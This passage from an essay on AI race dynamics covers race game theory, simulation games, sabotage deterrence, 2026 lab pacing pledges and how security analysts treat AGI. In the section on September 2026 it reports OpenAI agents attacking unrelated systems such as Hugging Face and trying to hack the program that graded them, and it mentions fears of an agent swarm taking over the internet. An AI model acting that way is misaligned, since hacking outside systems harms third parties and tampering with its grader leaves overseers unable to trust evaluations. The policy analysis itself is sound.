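The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and used machine tools across many industries. OpenAI likewise writes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than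 particular weapons. CSET's *National Power After AI* adds that a new technology favours states that already have what it requires, as railways favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that China's policymakers are more interested in efficient models, adoption and physical machines than in AGI, which might favor China on this view. But that focus doesn't guarantee successful adoption, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* doubts that China has an advantage in adoption.

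The answer may depend on which feedback loop contributes most to the take-off. A take-off through software would favour the United States, which has the leading laboratories and most of the chips. One that depended on factories, robots and power stations would give China more time to catch up and suit its strengths. Aschenbrenner estimated that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the entire existing capacity of the United States.

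## Judging whether competitors would slow down first

A race leads to a take-off only if the competitors keep going once they see the danger. Game theory can help judge whether they would, because it identifies each side's best choice given what the others are likely to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that later studies build on.

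### How a close race erodes safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

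A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then work out how much safety it can afford:

1. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability (its lead).
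2. If it does so, it can expect a payoff of almost *s* − lead, where *s* is the leader's safety level.
3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − enmity).
4. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two payoffs are equal, which happens at *s* = lead / enmity.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.1 to win, which would give it a payoff of 0.1. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3 rather than the 0.2 it would get by losing. When the lead is larger than the enmity, the formula gives a safety level above 1, and the leader takes full precautions.

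The table uses the formulas from the paper to give the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and so does adding teams in all of these cases. Surprisingly, disaster is always least likely when teams don't know where they stand. A team that doesn't know this only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting precautions. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut them a great deal to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking the risk.

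OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses partly to help laboratories agree on a common pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, a team becomes less careful when it learns that a rival is close. But teams in the model can't make agreements, and a real agreement would need such figures. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Publishing the figures could therefore add to the danger if no agreement follows.

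The model also assumes that the most a team can lose in a disaster is the value of the prize. That seems far too low if the disaster could be human extinction.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer shared restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. The earlier security dilemma example was a trust dilemma until a bigger prize for racing alone turned it into a prisoner's dilemma.

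In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumption that the first superintelligence would let a state defeat any military. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that powerful could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and even if it didn't escape, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody build the system.

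The paper's example gives each side a payoff of 10 for shared restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back while the other races. (The published table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best in every case. The order here follows the paper's description.) If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

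Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement. But the threshold is low because they give shared restraint a very high value. With a value of 3, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 50 per cent.

The kind of dilemma also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose winning is worth 10, a catastrophe −100 and a joint pause 3, and let *p* be the chance that racing alone ends in catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth:

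10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*

This is more than 3 only if *p* is below 7/110, or about 6 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 3 per cent would break a joint pause if it could, while one that puts it at 15 per cent would keep to it. Two governments that value every outcome the same way could still disagree about whether to pause, because they estimate the technology's risk differently.

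If a rival is already racing, fear of catastrophe may not restrain anyone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether one side races or both do, and that winning is worth 10, losing 0 and catastrophe −100. Holding back then has an expected value of −15. Racing with an even chance of winning has an expected value of 0.85 × 5 − 15, or −10.75, which is better. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, racing would still be better by the same 4.25 points, because a side that held back would face the same risk of catastrophe.

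*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In the simple calculation, this happens only because one side's restraint does not reduce the danger. Suppose instead that two racers take more risks than one, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent when both race and 15 per cent when only one does. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 20 = −16, slightly worse than the −15 from holding back, and a worse catastrophe would widen the gap. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether a second competitor makes the first one more reckless, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that it does.

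Katzke and Futerman give a similar warning about their own argument. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. The trust dilemma avoids this outcome only if American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely.

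### When a moratorium would serve both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race or pause. One state can be ahead of the other, and a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. A state that wins by racing has an assumed 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses still develops AI, but more slowly and with no risk, so one state eventually wins even when both pause.

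The outcome depends mostly on *C*, the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Assumptions | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and more capability almost ensures victory | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
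| The same, but victory is less certain | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A pause is more attractive to competitors when they doubt that a sprint would succeed or when winning would gain them less. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AI therefore also supports the possibility of restraint, because states that could still deter an attack would have less to fear from losing the race.

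A large lead can make a pause harder to sustain. When *C* = 3 in the first row, two equal states could both pause if they trusted each other. If one state instead had an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behaved alike, it would pause whatever its rival did. But the rival could raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader paused, and at this value of *C* the gamble is worth it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". If the model is right, a comfortable American lead would make it easier for the United States to pause and tempt China to race while it did.

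The paper shows that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, which refutes critics who say it never can be. It is less convincing about whether governments are close to wanting one. Roussel and colleagues infer that governments' estimates of *C* are rising from open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a change of president can quickly undo some of this evidence. The 15 per cent risk is also an estimate from surveys of researchers, and two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues add that real governments face elections and internal rivalries, which can lead them to act against the country's long-term interest.

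### What players did in simulated races

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, people play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". Each turn covers about two years. Players can invest in research or safety, steal secrets, sign treaties and attack each other. If a team deploys transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

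Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what three facilitators remembered from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In almost all of the games, the facilitators gave teams an explicit choice to delay deployment because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it, though many players already knew about AI risk. Players in company roles often spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was while neglecting it in their own research.

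The parties agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly in only a few games. After such an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement that the winner will leave the other side's political system alone. Without one, the losers may see the winner's AI as a threat to their existence.

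Games are weak evidence about governments. The losses aren't real, and players who know it's the last turn no longer have a reputation to protect. The designers also built the game partly to teach people about catastrophic risk, which may have influenced its rules. The findings come from the facilitators' memories, so they can't show exactly how often players made each choice. Still, players who pretended to care about safety could have delayed without losing anything real, and they didn't, so the temptation to finish seems strong even when the prize is imaginary.

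### Deterrence by sabotage

Competitors might also slow down because they fear an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try.

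Unlike a treaty, the threat doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But they have to detect the project in time, and a software explosion requires no construction that a satellite could spot. Even METR, with weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's pace.

The attacker must also judge the project dangerous enough to justify risking war. Suppose a state values the loss of its independence at −100 and a war at −200, and believes that an attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. An attack that was certain to stop the project would have an expected value of −20, so the state should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of ending its independence. An early attack may look unjustified, and a later one may fail because the rival has copied its model to other sites. Nobody has agreed on how much progress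 would count as a bid for dominance.

Katzke and Futerman see the same incentive as a reason to fear a race. A state that expected a limited response might attack American data centres or chip factories with conventional weapons, and the conflict could escalate. The games also suggest that fear of an attack does not reliably restrain the leader. This is only indirect evidence, since a threat declared in advance might deter better than one the leader had to guess at. The strategy might persuade a cautious government to slow down, but it could lead to war if it failed.

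### Companies that slowed down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in a statement covered by The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The models above suggest that such a promise is hard to keep because a company that pauses alone gives up its lead while barely reducing the danger if others continue.

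OpenAI's behaviour in September fits the models and the games less well. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company in a close race therefore held back a model over safety, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a laboratory can still use an unreleased model in its own research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

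Also in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

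The essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that agreed to slow down to escape a prisoner's dilemma might break the law.

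Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that all these proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators without legal powers might end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Evaluators could also hope for much better-paid jobs at the company they were checking. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and Karpf's criticism is mostly an argument for giving the evaluators legal powers.

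### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls for laws covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the general pace of development. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also supports export controls against China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that a country committed to racing avoids rules that slow its own AI development and tries to slow that of its competitors. Amodei has abandoned the first policy but still supports the second.

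Anthropic also took some steps on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Citing Reuters, Parekh adds that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the voluntary measures to cost the company much.

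Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He had compared the first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. After the second essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 kilometres an hour.

The total delay depends on how many generations of AI remain before the dangerous stage. Häggström assumes six for the sake of argument. Anthropic's own wait of 14 days per generation would then add up to 84 days, and the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. On these figures, only the law would provide roughly the "extra year or two" for safety research that Amodei hoped in September to gain by slowing down. Both totals are upper estimates, because researchers could keep working with older models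 during each wait.

A minimum wait rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, because infinitely many generations of at least 14 days each cannot fit into a finite time. But a 14-day minimum still allows up to 26 generations a year, so it would hardly restrain a fast take-off. A 90-day minimum would allow at most four a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Whether Amodei is right affects how long the laboratories need to wait. A few extra months at each stage may be plenty if careful engineering is enough to make AI safe, but if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, the laboratories need to wait until someone finds out, however long that takes.

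### Agreements involving governments

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

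None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu. A promise like this could still help in a trust dilemma if the auditors' reports showed each company that its rivals were keeping to it.

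Washington and Beijing have not gone as far. The White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents when it hosted a Chinese state visit in September. Amodei welcomes the hotline in a footnote to his second essay. The hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would make sabotage or war less likely, but it does not oblige either country to develop AI more slowly. Trump's talk in November of "joint guardrails" is a statement of intent.

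More ambitious plans for delay remain proposals. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published one in 2026 called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mechanism would apply only if the other leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had complied.

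### What outsiders could verify

Every step that a company or government had taken by early December 2026 was voluntary or had no effect on the pace of development.

| Step | Legal force | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shelved release | None | The release date, but not how OpenAI used the model internally |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None | What the evaluators are free to publish |
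| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None | Very little without internal records of how staff used the model |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None | Very little without records of its training runs |
| The White House Accord | None | The auditors' findings, if companies publish them |
| The US–China hotline | Does not limit development | Very little, since only the governments know what they leave out |
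| Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait | Binding if Congress passes it | Whatever the law requires companies to show inspectors |

Evaluators inside a company could check the 14-day wait fairly easily by looking at which models its researchers used on which days. An agreement between states is harder to check. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. The conflict is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is already used throughout the economy.

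Both problems make a treaty on AI in general unlikely to work. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence alone is more likely to succeed, because building superintelligence would need the very largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. Countries could keep those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would see fewer secrets.

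They concede in a footnote that this would become harder if more efficient algorithms made the necessary training runs much smaller, as now seems to be happening. Anthropic trained some of its most advanced models in 2026 with less compute than outsiders had assumed, and the software feedback loop can run on chips that also serve ordinary customers. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs could miss that loop. To cover it, inspectors would need to know how much research each laboratory's AI was doing and how much progress came from it. Anthropic kept much the same information out of METR's public report.

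## How geopolitical analyses have handled the question

Governments are unlikely to negotiate about AI that builds AI unless their advisers have thought about it. Many of those advisers study war, diplomacy and the balance of power, and for most of the past decade much of the best-known work in that field was about narrower kinds of AI.

### How to read an analysis for deferral

Analysts do not always say they are deferring AGI, but readers can usually tell from a paper's scope statement, definition of AI, time horizon and list of harms.

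In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, under the heading "What Type of Artificial Intelligence?", Horowitz (2018) describes a range that runs from AlphaGo, a program that only plays the board game Go, to a superintelligence that might take over the world. The article deals only with the narrow end of the range, "the capabilities that are most likely to emerge in the next generation", and covers the two decades to 2038. Horowitz justifies this choice partly by citing disagreement among experts, only half of whom expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. The effects the article covers are military, such as software that tags objects in drone footage, swarms of drones and faster command systems.

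A report's definition of AI can be a misleading guide to which systems it analyzes. When Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, it gave the Commission a definition of AI that included any "artificial system designed to think or act like a human", according to the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. AGI would fit that definition, but the Commission wrote mostly about much more limited systems. *National Power After AI*, from CSET (2021), uses a definition so broad that it neither includes nor excludes AGI. The harms a report considers are often more revealing. If it covers cyberattacks, disinformation and drones, but not AI that escapes control or improves itself, it is about present or near-future systems, however broad its definition.

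Analysts who leave out AGI are not always deferring the question. Superintelligence is irrelevant to a study of whether a drone's camera can distinguish a bus from a tank. One test is whether an analyst's conclusions would still hold if AGI arrived within the period studied. The drone study would be about as sound as before, but a forecast of the balance of power in 2038 might be badly wrong.

Most analyses treat AGI in one of four ways:

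1. They exclude it, either by saying so or by never raising it.
2. They mention it and move on.
3. They treat it as one scenario among several and explain what would be different if it came about.
4. They make it central.

### What analysts studied from 2016 to 2021

In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, Geist (2016) treated the race as a competition in military technology. He argued that it was already well under way because AI research had long been closely linked to defence. Campaigners wanted to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, but Geist replied that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or attack targets. He wanted researchers to develop a "security culture" and hold informal talks that could prepare the ground for arms control. None of this depends on AGI, which the article's abstract does not mention.

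In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The claim is more plausible for superintelligence than for narrow AI such as image recognition, but analysts who quoted it often went on to discuss narrow AI. Horowitz opens with the remark. CNAS's *The United States Can Be a World Leader in AI. Here's How* (2017) quotes it a few sentences after setting AGI aside as "still far off".

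The Dutch defence study *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (HCSS, 2017) explains the difference between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence in only about a page, in a chapter on what AI is. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, examined how AI could affect military, information and economic superiority. A reading list by Zwetsloot (2018) put Allen and Chan's study and Horowitz's article in its opening section, on "short- to medium-term" effects on international security. Zwetsloot recommended that section as the best starting point for most security questions, so newcomers who followed the advice would have begun with the near term.

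The most official example is the National Security Commission, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, who had led Project Maven. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called for decisions to speed up American innovation and to "defend against the malign uses of AI". The sixteen chapters of the Commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) cover subjects such as intelligence gathering, autonomous weapons, privacy and microelectronics, and no chapter title mentions AGI. The introduction warns of cyberattacks, disinformation, stolen data and cheap lethal drones. The final report lists "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" last among five frontiers of research. Yet the Commission knew that such judgements could quickly become outdated, noting that five years earlier few people would have predicted programs whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human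 prose".

The Commission gave AGI little attention, but it treated the race as an immediate concern. It wanted the government to ensure that the United States "wins this innovation competition" and warned that China could overtake the country within a decade. In its opening argument, the Commission gave reasons to develop AI faster without considering what might happen if AI took over that development.

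Leaving out a take-off can also change the answers to narrower questions. Horowitz expects early military leads in AI to be short if commercial companies do most of the research, because their methods would soon spread to other countries' armed forces. This conclusion is most reliable if progress stays fairly steady. During a take-off, a follower only a few months behind could face a much wider gap, as the earlier calculation showed, so copying that is fast enough to limit a lead today might then be too slow.

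Horowitz's other main argument, that a technology matters less than how organisations use it, would hold up better. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned it into a mobile airfield. Armed forces with far better AI than their rivals could fail to make good use of it, as the British navy did with the carrier.

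### Early exceptions

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race itself as a hazard. They distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, such as a temptation to cut corners. The paper jointly won the best-paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society, but that conference was mainly for people who study AI, not for specialists in international relations. The paper is only five pages long and covers the dangers of competition rather than the likelihood of an intelligence explosion.

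*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a few more exceptions in its footnotes. In 2016 Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne published an article on strategy and AI in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Rendall and colleagues cite it on the danger that humans and a powerful AI might each have a reason to strike first. In a 2019 chapter, Maurizio Tinnirello used offensive realism, the theory that states seek power because no higher authority protects them, to discuss AI and global hegemony. The chapter appeared in a book on AI safety and security, which many scholars of international relations would have had no reason to read.

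### AGI in the analyses of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States race to acquire AGI, and by 2025 analysts at major research institutes were making AGI their main subject. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, lists these problems:

- a sudden "wonder weapon"
- a broader shift in the balance of power
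- help for non-experts who want to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems with agency of their own
- instability between states

Misuse is still on the list, but as one problem of five.

Mitre and Predd also helped edit the 2025 collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other's progress. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that speed is the danger because competitors cut corners. He expects that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

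Which of them is right depends partly on what happens after AGI arrives. If progress then slowed down, states might soon understand each other's systems again, as Kreps hopes. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities would keep changing, so the ambiguity could get worse. The editors make AGI central but defer the question of a take-off. Their introduction never mentions recursive self-improvement, and they treat "whether, when, and in what form" AGI will arrive as a broader debate and concentrate on competition. Fearon's chapter asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that "we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues read this as a reason for discounting the threat.

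The proposals in the collection have the same limit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards making military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. These might include special hardware or watermarks that inspectors could check. The standards could reassure a state that feared a hidden weapon, but they would not by themselves reveal how quickly a commercial laboratory's AI was improving its successors.

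*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, does discuss self-improvement. Zweibelson imagines an AI system that can write a doctoral dissertation in a month, makes a thousand copies of itself, and uses their discoveries to become more capable. But the article defines AGI as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human abilities in all relevant fields, which most other writers would call superintelligence. This definition obscures the question of how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Zweibelson mentions bottlenecks, but mainly as obstacles to reaching AGI.

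In his 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal treats superintelligence as one of several scenarios. He says it could arrive in three to five years and transform geopolitics if present trends continue, but that "superintelligence is not a given". If it does arrive, he writes, self-improving AI could leave countries such as India and Japan unable to catch up, and a company with superintelligence could use cyberattacks or new weapons to seize power.

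Segal gives the scenario much more than a passing mention, but it has less effect on Segal's main advice, which is to build strong relationships with the laboratories and adopt rules that support innovation. Segal warns that government overreach will slow innovation. Whether slower innovation would be good or bad depends a great deal on how likely a dangerous take-off is.

Hal Brands's edited book *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) also treats AGI as part of a broader subject. Paul Scharre's chapter, "The AGI Moment", offers recommendations for "an uncertain future". Rendall and colleagues cite it on the obstacles that even brilliant ideas face in procurement and production. They also cite Jim Baker's chapter, "Machines and Order", on the possibility that AGI could help countries make binding commitments. A workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, is more insistent, and its main finding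 is that governments must prepare for a "full range" of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

### Where present dangers still come first

Some recent work still concentrates on the uses of existing AI. Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security, released by a conference secretariat. They include human control over the use of nuclear weapons, responsible monitoring, and preventing AI from enabling attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. The principle that "AI must protect human survival" is broad enough to cover a loss of control over AI, but neither AGI nor self-improving AI appears in any of the seven.

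An essay from the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute opens with the Pentagon's plan to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". It questions whether an unrestrained arms race would make anyone safer, and recommends diplomacy to reduce the risk of escalation. The race it discusses is at least partly about weapons, as it was for Geist ten years earlier.

Other analysts name the larger danger but rank it below familiar ones or give it much less space. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, raises the possibility of human extinction and warns that people may lose control of AI altogether, but it identifies the most acute risks as cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The *Qiushi* essay likewise has only one sentence on an intelligence explosion.

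### How common is deferral?

Rendall and colleagues claim that scholars of international relations have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, but they give no count. Zweibelson, writing from a military perspective, similarly recalls that until recently strategists and foreign-policy experts "could chortle and snort" at people who predicted advanced AI. Both descriptions fit the older examples above.

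| Treatment of AGI | 2016–2021 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded or never raised | Geist; Horowitz | The seven principles described by the Arms Control Association |
| Mentioned briefly | CNAS; National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | The *Qiushi* essay |
| One scenario among several | – | Segal; Brands's *Geopolitics of AI* |
| Central | – | Mitre and Predd; Kreps and colleagues; Zweibelson |

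The table uses chosen examples rather than a representative sample, so it shows that each treatment exists but not how common it is. The older examples are mostly well-known works on military AI, while several of the newer ones were included because they are about AGI. The table omits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh because they wrote about the race itself rather than a particular level of AI. The other early exceptions, if included, would fill some of the gaps in the middle column.

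A proper count would use a random sample of all the articles on AI in a set of international relations journals. If 80 out of 100 left AGI aside, the true share would probably be between about 71 and 87 per cent. The researchers would also have to decide whether to include articles on drones or export licences where AGI isn't relevant. Including them would make deferral look more common than it is.

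Some of the same people and institutions have changed their approach, which is better evidence that the pattern has weakened. Horowitz, who left AGI out in 2018, helped edit the 2025 collection on the race to build it. Schmidt's Commission concentrated on nearer dangers in 2021, but Schmidt co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. CNAS, which had called AGI "still far off" in 2017, published a report on superpowers and AGI in 2026.

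But these people and institutes pay unusually close attention to technology, and some of the new work has dedicated funding. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which jointly commissioned the 2025 collection, receives gifts from supporters including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Their money can still increase the number of studies about AGI, so an increase does not prove that other analysts have changed their minds.

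## Deciding when setting the question aside is justified

An analyst can have a good reason to leave AGI out of one study, even if that reason would not justify a whole ministry or academic field ignoring it. Much of the disagreement about deferring the question comes from treating these two decisions as one.

### Present misuse needs action now

Officials can identify the people harmed by a biased algorithm, a leak of private data or a self-driving car, try a remedy, and correct it if it fails. Nobody can test a remedy for an intelligence explosion that way, and a parliament that spends its time on superintelligence may neglect harms its voters already suffer. Baum (2016) recounts that the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford made this complaint, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

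Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) makes a similar case about national security. The essay, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. Lindsay worries more about dangers that could arise with today's systems: commanders who expect too much of AI, officers who depend on it until they can barely read or think for themselves, and governments that stumble into long wars AI fails to win.

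These are strong reasons to give present harms most of the attention, but not all of it. Suppose a field has 100 analysts and present misuse deserves 90 of them. If each analyst separately chooses the more urgent subject, all 100 will study misuse and none will study a take-off, even though each choice is sensible.

The speed of AI progress also affects present harms. A government that takes three years to install a defence against cyberattacks may plan for attackers whose AI has improved for three years at today's pace. If the pace doubles, the attackers' AI will have improved by as much as six years at today's pace would bring.

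Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores the possibility of losing control of superintelligence "drastically incomplete". That criticism is fair for a study of who would win a race to build superintelligence, but too strong for a study of biased algorithms.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

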